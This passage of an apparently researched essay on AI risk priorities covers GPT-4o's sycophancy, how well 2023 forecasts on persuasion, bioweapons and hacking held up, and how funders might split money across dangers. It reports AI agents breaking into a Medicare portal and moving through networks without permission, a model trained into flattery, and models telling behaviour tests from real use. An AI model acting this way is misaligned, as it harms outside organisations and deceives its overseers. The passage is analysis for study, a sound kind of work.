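Defenders of the new priorities answer that these harms are correctable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after it began releasing it, whereas nobody can recall a virus or a stolen copy of a model's parameters. This difference is a good reason to put stricter safeguards on weapons. But OpenAI reacted quickly largely because the flattery was so blatant, and a subtler fault could last for months. The rollback also did not address most of what the lawsuits concern. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before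 the update, and the November plaintiffs object to GPT-4o as a whole. The model could well have been too agreeable both before the update and after its withdrawal.

Defenders also say that catastrophe policies were never meant to cover every harm. A company uses a threshold of thousands of deaths to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without special protection, and applying that threshold to bad advice would either make it meaningless or stop nearly every release. This argument justifies leaving emotional harm off the catastrophe list, but it doesn't justify how weak the tests for it were elsewhere in April 2025.

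Consumer protection is the obvious place for this work. Courts and state attorneys general have long experience with unsafe products and false advertising, and Character.AI restricted under-18s as lawsuits against it mounted, so legal pressure may already have changed a product. But legal action usually comes after the injury. Garcia waited 15 months for a settlement, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the California cases could take years. A company that releases several major updates a year can change its chatbot many times before a court rules on the version that caused the harm.

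The strongest argument against the charge of overcorrection is that emotional harm and political persuasion are different problems. A persuasive model changes what people believe, while a sycophantic one confirms it. OpenAI's old persuasion category compared models with op-eds and human campaigners, and the April update could easily have passed such a test. Restoring persuasion to the tracked list would therefore probably not have caught it. Emotional harm had never been on OpenAI's list, so the shift in focus from misinformation to hacking did not remove a safeguard against it.

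The two problems are connected, though, by how developers train models. The thumbs-up signal trained GPT-4o to write what people approve of, and the reward models in the persuasion experiments picked out what changes people's minds. Both methods use people's reactions as the score, and can raise that score while harming something nobody is measuring, such as accuracy or the user's health. A team that tested how each new model influences users, whether by pleasing them or by changing their minds, could cover both problems with many of the same methods and staff.

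Such a team would take little away from work on weapons or hacking, since the clinicians who rated OpenAI's answers would not otherwise have been testing exploits. A company will tolerate only so much delay to its releases, and every new test that can block a release uses up some of that tolerance. This drawback is probably modest for a test that needs neither secret facilities nor months of laboratory work.

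### What each side has to show

Release testing in early 2025 gave emotional harm too little weight, as OpenAI largely concedes in its post-mortem. The broader claim that the field focused too much on hacking and weapons needs more evidence. Its supporters would have to show that better-tested chatbots leave people measurably better off, and by enough to justify moving money or staff from other dangers. The sycophancy experiments are a start, but they cover single conversations, whereas the people in the lawsuits had often talked to a chatbot for months.

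Defenders have to show that somebody else is dealing with the problem in time, not just that courts and regulators could in principle. A company could support this argument by publishing each new model's rates of harmful answers, checked by an outside group, so that people could see whether ordinary product testing was working without the problem being on the catastrophe list.

A long randomised trial comparing more and less agreeable chatbots would help settle the question for both sides, but OpenAI may be reluctant to run one because the plaintiffs in 33 lawsuits against it would want to see the results.

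## Which dangerous capability was expected first, and which arrived first?

In 2023 the head of OpenAI expected AI to become extraordinarily persuasive early on, the head of Anthropic warned most urgently about biological weapons, and the UK government put cyberattacks and fraud first. By late 2026 AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers, but there were no known biological attacks using AI.

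Whether a forecast was right depends on what counts as arrival. A capability could be said to arrive when a model passes a test, when a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, or when harm occurs. These events can be years apart. For example, a model might outscore virologists one year and lead its developer to add safeguards the next, even if no attack ever follows.

### Superhuman persuasion

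On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He also predicted "some very strange outcomes" in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* notes that he did not say what these outcomes might be.

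He gave no date or definition either. If "superhuman" means better than skilled people at the same task, the prediction has come true for written conversation. Models beat elite debaters in 2026 while still doing worse than people at some other kinds of work. Two months after the post, OpenAI set a much higher standard by using the word only for its critical level of persuasion. No experiment has come close to showing persuasion at that level, and even the effect of the models that beat the debaters mostly faded within months.

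The prediction is also easier to fulfil than it looks. A system can't be superhuman at general intelligence until it is superhuman at nearly everything, so almost any single skill will reach that level earlier. This is as true of hacking and mathematics as it is of persuasion, so the post gives no reason to prepare for persuasion before hacking.

AI researchers had similar worries in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 1,345 researchers about 11 scenarios. The most common serious concern was false information (86%), followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%), and 73% were concerned about dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses. None of the top five scenarios involved AI systems acting on their own. The results aren't a forecast, because the question covered the next thirty years and respondents could be concerned about a scenario either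 because it was likely or because it would be disastrous.

### Biological weapons

Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) lists misinformation as a short-term risk, large-scale destruction through biology as a risk in two to three years, and loss of control as a long-term risk with no date. Anthropic had spent six months studying the hard steps in making a biological weapon and found that models could help with some of them, but unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that models would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place.

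He was therefore predicting that a model without safeguards could guide someone through every hard step by some point between July 2025 and July 2026. Models acquired much of the knowledge on time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

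*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial of whether AI models give novices practical help in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the necessary materials to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without.

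Those percentages amount to about four and five people, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Its result is still hard to reconcile with models that supply every missing piece. The trial is also better evidence than AISI's observation that novices who consulted a model more were more likely to succeed, because the keenest novices may simply have asked more questions. But the trial used models from the very start of Amodei's window, and those of mid-2026 were much more capable.

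Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists and overestimated how well novices would do with it in the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey. For the laboratory trial, the median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 27% of novices with models would succeed, about five times the actual figure.

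Virologists made the worst predictions about the trial (a median of 40%) and superforecasters the best (16%). Superforecasters had done worse than experts at predicting AI test scores. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 9.3% chance to the score that models later reached on a set of mathematics problems, while experts gave it 21.4%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters may just be more cautious about AI in general, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is slow and less accurate when it is fast.

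### Cyberattack

In *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023 ahead of an international summit on AI safety, the UK government predicted that digital risks such as hacking and fraud would be the most likely and most damaging up to 2025, and that risks to politics would become as significant. The prediction about politics was less accurate, since researchers found no good evidence that AI had changed a national election in 2024.

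The document also called the full automation of hacking by 2025 "unlikely", which it defined as a probability of 25% to 35%. That was a good forecast, because no model completed AISI's simulated attack on even a small company network until April 2026. If "by 2025" includes the whole year, though, the forecast was right by only a few months.

The longer paper published alongside it, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, is much harder to score because it mostly describes what "may" or "could" happen. It mentions agents that carry out cyberattacks by themselves, sycophantic answers that lead to harmful behaviour, and a companion chatbot user who was "happily retired from human relationships". All of these became important, but a reader in 2023 could not have picked them out from the many other possibilities in the paper.

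The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a narrower forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024. The report said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Its proposed test was a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks, which is a weak test because attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

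The NCSC's table of how much AI would help attackers at each stage is more useful. The NCSC predicted that novices would get the most help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and none with lateral movement (getting from one hacked computer to others on the same network), where even skilled attackers would get minimal help. This still looked reasonable when the two-year forecast period ended in January 2026, but three months later Mythos Preview succeeded on AISI's simulated network. The NCSC had assumed that there would be no major AI breakthrough and had advised readers to keep that assumption under review. A hospital that read the table but didn't follow that advice would have been unprepared.

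### Questions fixed in advance

The easiest forecasts to score come from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered questions about the end of 2025. Several questions were about the risk ratings OpenAI gave its models at the time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
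|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Will OpenAI's cyber rating rise from low to medium? | 60% chance | Yes |
| Will its autonomy rating rise from low to medium? | 65% chance | Yes |
| Will its weapons rating rise from medium to high? | 30% chance | Yes |
| Will its persuasion rating rise from medium to high? | 40% chance | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |

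A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(*probability given* − *outcome*)²

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The three median forecasts with a result score 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

Most of that comes from the weapons question, whose answer is disputable. OpenAI had changed its framework in April 2025, and AI Digest expected in its own update, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), that the question would be impossible to resolve. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, partly because of GPT-5.2. Without the weapons question, the score improves to 0.14. Three questions are too few to show much about anyone's skill, and they measure OpenAI's declarations rather than harm.

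### Break-ins by OpenAI's agents

A developer's own agents carried out the best-documented real break-ins of 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending in Australia on 19 June without the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

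OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September. The agency took another day and a half to notice the email. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

There were warning signs before the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent use the board and agents go online without permission. The agents also got into the systems of other organisations, including a customer of the cloud company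 Modal Labs.

In September OpenAI published six cases, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total was 19, mostly from May and June, and OpenAI had rated two of the newest four "critical" (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). These numbers partly reflect how hard OpenAI looked. Another developer might have published none because it never searched its records.

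The NCSC had divided its 2024 table by type of human attacker, from well-funded states to opportunistic criminals, so it had no category for an AI agent that broke into a system while doing an assigned task. Amodei had expected control problems to come later than biological misuse, but the first ones, which were minor, appeared just within the three years he had given for biological misuse.

### The Binance theft

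In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only this tool, which belonged to Binance, was new and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the theft is little evidence of what criminals can do with a capable model. It fits a different warning in the UK government's 2023 forecast, that organisations would give attackers a new way in by building AI into important systems. The loss is well above the $1 billion in OpenAI's 2026 definition of severe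 harm, so whether AI has already contributed to a severe cyber incident depends on how much of the theft one attributes to the tool.

### How the order changes

The table gives an early date for each kind of arrival. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems. A score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts, and the best model had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025.

| Danger | A model passes a test | A developer declares a threshold | Harm occurs in the world |
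|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | April 2025: matches top virologists | 2025: OpenAI's High level | No known attack |
| AI research automation | 2025: beats the expert score on RE-Bench | November 2026: Anthropic's threshold | None directly |
| Cyberattack | April 2026: completes a simulated network attack | August 2026: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | June 2026: agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
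| Manipulation | 2026: beats elite debaters in text | None before OpenAI dropped the category | January 2024: fake Biden calls, effect on votes unknown |
| Emotional harm | No comparable test | None set | October 2024: lawsuit over a teenager's death, cause disputed |

Biological weapons come first when capabilities are ordered by tests or by declarations, and last when they are ordered by harm. The reverse is true of manipulation. People were using AI to deceive voters before models could outargue a good debater, because making a crude fake doesn't require much skill. The first two columns are most useful for deciding what to build safeguards for, and the last is most useful for helping victims.

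Choosing different events would change the dates. Criminals were using AI in cyberattacks before June 2026, although people were still directing the attacks. Measured by OpenAI's lower "medium" level, persuasion and weapons were both ahead of cyber and autonomy at the end of 2024. Altman's instinct about persuasion looks better on that measure than it does in the table.

### What the errors have in common

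Several of these forecasts were worded too vaguely to be proven wrong. "Superhuman" has at least two reasonable meanings, and "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%. Forecasters can easily avoid vagueness about probability by using a scale like the UK government's, which assigns a numerical range to each term.

Many of the 2023 forecasts also seem to have extrapolated from writing text, which was what AI then did best. Amodei told the Senate that most systems were passive and merely conversed with users, and the UK government noted that agents often got stuck in loops. Forecasters who saw machines write fluently would more readily think of propaganda, phishing emails and laboratory instructions than of an agent that fails on one government website and then breaks into another.

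Training on tasks that a program can check helped change this, but reasoning models appeared only in late 2024, so few people in 2023 could have allowed for them. By the time of the AI Digest survey, forecasters had mostly caught up. They were almost exactly right about the best scores in mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and RE-Bench (1.1 and 1.13), and too optimistic about a set of programming tasks (88% and 80.9%). Hacking was the main exception. Forecasts there were too low, partly because the survey gave the best Cybench score at the time as 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Adding the forecasters' expected gain of 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which halves the error.

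Epoch AI found two other reasons in the forecasters' comments. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

Customers found AI models useful sooner than forecasters expected. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters therefore do not always overestimate practical effects, although in biology they underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory.

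### Hindsight and successful warnings

Famous predictions are a biased sample because people remember the striking ones, such as Altman's post, which had 3.7 million views. Hardly anyone quotes a 2023 prediction that nothing much would happen. In hindsight, a critic can also choose the reading of "superhuman" that makes Altman look right or wrong.

Surveys with fixed questions avoid only some of this selection. AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. The persuasion question shows another kind of selection, since a company can make a forecast impossible to score if it stops publishing the measurement.

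Warnings are harder to score than other forecasts because they may prevent what they predict. Amodei's warning was explicitly conditional on a lack of safeguards, and developers have since added them, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove him wrong. But a warning can't be tested if every year without an attack counts in its favour. A fairer method is to test the capability with the safeguards removed, as Active Site did for some of its models.

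A few years without a human-caused epidemic are weak evidence that the risk is low. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Even at 1.5% a year, it would take about 46 years for such an epidemic to become more likely than not. The experts also thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That difference is too small to confirm by counting epidemics within a useful time. Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would take eight weeks.

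## Should effort follow the fastest-growing capability or be spread across several?

Spending everything on one danger makes sense only if the last dollar spent there does as much good as the first. Usually it does less, so it is better to spread the money, with the largest share going where the expected harm is greatest. A slow-growing danger whose safeguards take years to build can also need money sooner than a fast-growing one.

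### The case for following growth

The main argument for following the fastest-growing capability is that less time remains to prepare for it. Cotton-Barratt argued that work on a danger counts for more when others will have little time to join in. Safeguards also take time to put in place. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers in 2026 still had no known patch in November, so a funder who waits for an attack before paying for faster repairs will be late.

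The effects of delay can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, so a hacking skill that only closed models have today will probably be available to everyone within about a year. Later funding can still pay for repairs, but by then developers will no longer be able to restrict access to the skill.

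The argument is strongest for AI research automation, because faster research could shorten the time left to address every other danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from these data that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the new rate, what used to be a year's progress takes OpenAI just over seven weeks. The loss figures alone don't establish how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research, but a funder who reviews priorities once a year could miss a great deal between reviews.

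Growth rate is only a rough guide to urgency, though. A capability at a thousandth of its threshold that doubles every four months will take 40 months to reach it, while one at half its threshold that doubles once a year will take 12.

### The case for spreading

OpenAI's loss record also shows how suddenly a trend can break. A forecast that extended the old trend at the end of 2025 would have been wrong within a few months, and one that extends the new trend may be wrong too. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up the first stage of training. On this account, when the company fixed the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary research and from unused computing power.

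If that is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the same data as evidence that pre-training has not reached its limit. The two readings are compatible, and nine months of data from one company can't show how long the fast rate will last.

Trends also change when developers find new training methods. On three measures of ability, Epoch AI got the best fit with separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML's unusual problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. An ability that grows slowly today could speed up once developers find a good way to train it. Persuasion may be one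 such ability, since reward models can already learn which replies change people's minds.

People also notice growth mainly where it is easy to measure. A study in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed automatic tests. If that share stayed constant, accounting for it would lower estimates of what models can do but wouldn't change the growth rate. The bias is worse for dangers that nobody tests repeatedly, because their growth goes unnoticed.

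For loss of control, the tests may be getting less reliable. Another of METR's *Notes* compares 19 tests of whether models behave as intended with 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell them apart, often because a situation looked fake. A steady result on a test of behaviour could mean that models are no more dangerous than before, or that they now recognise the test.

Another reason to spread effort is that visible dangers attract funding from others. A presidential order followed Mythos Preview's hacking skill within two months, and companies have their own reasons to pay for cyber defence. This argument fails if each funder stays out of cybersecurity because it expects the others to pay.

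Finally, expertise is slow to rebuild. *Worldview Diversification*, published by Open Philanthropy's partner foundation Good Ventures, argues that having staff who know many causes lets a funder adjust as it learns. It gives no data for this, but a simple calculation shows when keeping such staff would be worthwhile. Suppose that a small misinformation team costs $1 million a year to keep, that rebuilding it would take two years, and that there is a 10% chance each year of urgently needing it. The funder would pay about $10 million, on average, before the team was needed. Keeping the team is worthwhile if a two-year delay while rebuilding it would do more than $10 million of harm.

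### A budget example

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder has $10 million to divide between a fast-growing danger, such as hacking, and a slow-growing one, such as manipulation. The "stakes" of a danger stand for how much good the work does, given how bad the danger is and how tractable. If the fast trend holds, the stakes are 90 for hacking and 10 for manipulation. If it breaks, perhaps because developers turn from training on code to training on people's reactions, they are 30 and 40. The funder thinks there is a 70% chance that the trend holds, so the expected stakes are

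*hacking* = 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72

*manipulation* = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19

If returns are constant, each $1 million spent on countering hacking does 72 units of good, compared with 19 for manipulation. The funder should therefore spend all $10 million on countering hacking, despite the 30% chance that manipulation will matter more.

With logarithmic returns, if *x* is the amount spent on hacking in millions, the total good is

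72 × ln *x* + 19 × ln (10 − *x*)

The next dollar spent on hacking is worth 72/*x*, and the next dollar spent on manipulation is worth 19/(10 − *x*). These are equal when *x* is 72/91 of the budget, so hacking gets about $7.9 million (79%) and manipulation $2.1 million (21%). Each danger's share is proportional to its expected stakes. If the funder were certain that the trend would hold, manipulation would get only 10%, so the possibility that the trend breaks roughly doubles its share.

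The next table varies both assumptions. Its middle case comes from Good Ventures, which suggests that giving ten times as much in one area might do only twice as much good. Such returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic ones.

| Chance that the trend holds | Expected stakes (hacking, manipulation) | Hacking's share, constant returns | Hacking's share, ten times the money does twice the good | Hacking's share, logarithmic returns |
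|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84, 13 | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| 70% | 72, 19 | 100% | 87% | 79% |
| 50% | 60, 25 | 100% | 78% | 71% |
| 30% | 48, 31 | 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 10% | 36, 37 | 0% | 49% | 49% |

With constant returns, the whole budget moves from one danger to the other when the probability falls below 11%, even though the stakes are almost equal at that point. With diminishing returns, the split changes gradually, so an error in the probability matters less. If returns are logarithmic, a funder unsure whether the probability is 50% or 90% would still give hacking between 71% and 87% of the budget.

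The example assumes that nobody else is funding this work. Suppose other funders have already put $20 million into hacking and $0.5 million into manipulation, and that returns depend on total spending. The 79% then applies to the whole $30.5 million, including the funder's $10 million, so hacking should get $24.1 million in total. The funder should therefore give $4.1 million to hacking and $5.9 million to manipulation. If the others had put $40 million into hacking, the funder should give everything to manipulation. A funder may therefore be right to give nothing to a fast-growing danger that should receive most of the total funding.

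### When to start

The budget example ignores how long the work takes. A simple rule is to start when preparation takes as long as the threshold is expected to be away:

*latest start* = *expected time to threshold* − *preparation time*

Suppose models will cross a hacking threshold in 12 months, and a tool that installs patches automatically takes four months to build. Work on the tool can wait eight months. Suppose also that models will cross a biological threshold in four years, but a vaccine factory takes five years to build. Work on the factory should have started a year ago, even though the biological capability is growing more slowly. A funder might therefore spend most of this year's money on biological defenses and most of next year's on hacking defenses, even if hacking defenses get more in the long run.

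The rule gives no margin for error. If the capability is as likely to reach the threshold before the expected date as after it, work that starts at the last moment will be late half the time. A cautious planner would use an earlier date, such as one with only a 10% chance that the capability reaches the threshold before it.

Measurement errors alone can use up a margin of several months. If hacking estimates have the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible for METR's time horizons, and the doubling time is 4.7 months, models could reach the threshold 5.6 months sooner than planned. Counting people's failed attempts at the tasks as well as their successes would also raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

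Starting early also has a drawback, because people see distant dangers less clearly. The philosopher Toby Ord called this problem "nearsightedness" in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. Someone who spends ten years on one danger may find that another mattered more, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

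Ord made an exception for work that has to happen in sequence. Builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth, even with more workers, and researchers can't test a vaccine before designing it. He was unsure how many years of lead time such work needs, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. He also favoured starting early to build up resources with many uses, such as money, skills and political influence, because they keep their value if the danger changes.

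This suggests starting early on general resources and on work that requires a long sequence of steps, and leaving the details of a specific safeguard until the danger is clearer. But a fast-growing danger may become clear only a few months before it arrives.

### Two rules for dividing money

Large philanthropic funders have faced the same choice between causes. Karnofsky (2016) set out one answer, worldview diversification, for Open Philanthropy. A worldview is a set of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four that guide its grants: helping people now in measurable ways, preventing global catastrophes, speeding up science and technology, and including animals among those helped. Coefficient Giving generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without trying to measure them all on one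 scale.

Most of the dangers in a ranking of AI capabilities fall under the second of these worldviews, so the rule doesn't help a funder split money between countering hacking and countering biological weapons. It is more useful for deciding whether to fund work on emotional harm. A donor who wants measurable benefits for people alive today might put safer companion chatbots first, while one who wants to prevent catastrophes might give them nothing. A funder who finds both views reasonable could set aside some money for each.

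One objection to spreading funding, which Coefficient Giving acknowledges, is that an investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one, and a philanthropist has even less reason to hedge because doing no good is not like going bankrupt. Coefficient Giving replies that it is uncertain about values as well as facts, and that the best opportunities under each worldview run out. The point about opportunities running out is more useful for AI dangers, because it applies even to a funder with only one worldview.

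*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) objects to budgets that stay fixed from year to year. Suppose a funder spends $1 million every year on protection against hacking and another $1 million on protection against manipulation. This year $1 million buys two units of protection against hacking or six against manipulation, because the manipulation projects are better. Next year the figures are reversed. Over the two years, the funder gets eight units of each kind of protection. It would get 12 of each by spending $2 million on manipulation this year and $2 million on hacking next year, assuming the second million does as much good as the first.

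The funder makes more progress on both dangers without having to decide how they compare. But it has to predict this year that hacking will have better projects next year, and a fast-growing danger may need work sooner. The staff who work on hacking would in effect be lending money to their colleagues, and they might not get it back if priorities change.

The other rule is to equalise marginal benefits. A funder keeps moving money to wherever the next dollar does the most good, until it does equal good everywhere. The 79% split in the budget example follows this rule, because at that point extra money does about 9.1 units of good per million on either danger. Open Philanthropy has used the rule in global health, where it converts benefits into a common unit. It values a year of healthy life at about three times as much as doubling one person's income for a year.

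AI dangers have no agreed unit of comparison. The Delphi study and OpenAI's 2025 framework differ about a thousandfold in the weight they give to lives relative to money, and a funder's choice between them would matter far more than any probability in the table. The rule also allocates effort in small steps, so it can miss projects that do little until they are nearly complete, such as getting every DNA supplier to check its orders.

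### What a researcher can do

A researcher can't sensibly spend 79% of a career studying hacking and 21% studying manipulation, because it takes years to become an expert in either. The field can still cover several dangers if different people specialise in different ones. Coefficient Giving similarly thinks smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area.

Someone choosing a specialty should consider which skills will be scarce when their training ends. A biologist who began two years of retraining in cybersecurity when Mythos Preview appeared would finish in the spring of 2028. By then many others may have made the same move, and too few biologists may be working on AI risks. Continuing to work on a slower-growing danger can also be wasted effort, if the danger never becomes serious or if developers solve it in the course of improving their products.

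General skills hedge against both mistakes. A person who can run randomised trials could study persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots, or how much models help novices in a laboratory. But a generalist may know too little about any one subject and, for example, design a biology trial that leaves out the hardest step.

### What a funder can do

A funder that puts most of its money into one danger still needs to find out whether another is speeding up. The most direct way is to pay for basic monitoring, with the same tests given to each major new model. Researchers could repeat one persuasion experiment with a one-month follow-up to track manipulation, and the eight-week laboratory trial to track biology. Each test should stay the same for at least a few models, even if a better one comes along, because results from different tests don't give a growth rate.

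Monitoring can give false reassurance if models recognise the test or if the test covers the wrong thing. For instance, a persuasion experiment would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. Casper and Mindermann therefore recommend quick, broad searches for unknown risks before a model's release. These searches are less useful for measuring trends, so a funder needs to support both monitoring and broad searches.

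Monitoring also does little good if all the money is already committed. Suppose the funder in the budget example spends half of its $10 million now, $4 million on hacking and $1 million on manipulation, and learns within a year whether the trend has held. If it has, the best overall split is 90% for hacking and 10% for manipulation, which the funder can reach by putting the remaining $5 million into hacking. If the trend has broken, the best split is 43% for hacking and 57% for manipulation, which the funder can reach by adding $0.3 million to hacking and $4.7 million to manipulation. But half the work starts a year late, which could be disastrous if the lead time for hacking has already run out.

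The funder also needs a trigger, a rule fixed in advance for when to move the reserve. For example, it might move $2 million to biology if novices with a new model complete twice as many laboratory tasks as novices with only the internet. Without such a rule, staff who have spent years working on hacking can keep finding reasons to wait for more data.

AI companies are discussing similar triggers for their own work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This would tie the pace of development to progress on safeguards, which a forecast of dates can't do.

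Any trigger that depends on one measure can miss important progress and distort what people work on. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A company under a limit on loss would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also use the wait to find better training methods. Similarly, if a funder tied its reserve to one hacking benchmark, applicants would have a reason to concentrate on that benchmark.

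Using several measures helps only if they cover different kinds of work. Epoch AI's three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so their agreement is little evidence about persuasion. A trigger can also be reached for the wrong reason. If gw is right, a trigger tied to OpenAI's loss curve would have shifted funding in 2026 because one company had fixed an old problem. And the best data may be secret, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, so outsiders might not know that a company had reached a trigger.

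### What a government can do

Governments can pay for work with the longest lead times, such as vaccine factories, and can require companies to share information that a private funder would have to request. They are also well placed to support work that helps against several dangers at once. Casper and Mindermann list five needs that recur across all their areas:

- agreed thresholds for risk
- secure facilities where outsiders can test models
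- better safety management inside companies
- shared reporting of incidents
- hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping its commitments without revealing secrets

Work that addresses several dangers at once can be worthwhile even if it is less effective against each one than specialised work. Suppose a government has divided its spending so that a little more money would do equal good against either of two dangers. A project that helps with both then does more good for the same money than a specialised project if it is more than half as effective against each danger. With five dangers, it need only be more than a fifth as effective. Shared work also doesn't require a forecast of which trend will hold.

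A safeguard meant to cover several dangers can fail because people assume it covers one that it doesn't. A reporting system built for cyberattacks, for example, would ask when the incident began and which computers were affected. A parent whose child had slowly become dependent on a chatbot would have trouble filling in the form, and officials might conclude from the lack of reports that there was no problem. Better methods also achieve little if companies don't use them. According to Casper and Mindermann, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

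Governments find it hard to move money quickly, because legislatures usually set budgets a year at a time and each department defends its share. A trigger written into the budget would help, but a later government could cancel it. Preparing early is also politically risky. Cotton-Barratt warned that people who prepare loudly for a danger that doesn't arrive on schedule may look silly and find it harder to get attention later. A government can reduce this risk by choosing preparations that are useful anyway, such as a vaccine factory that makes flu vaccine in ordinary years.
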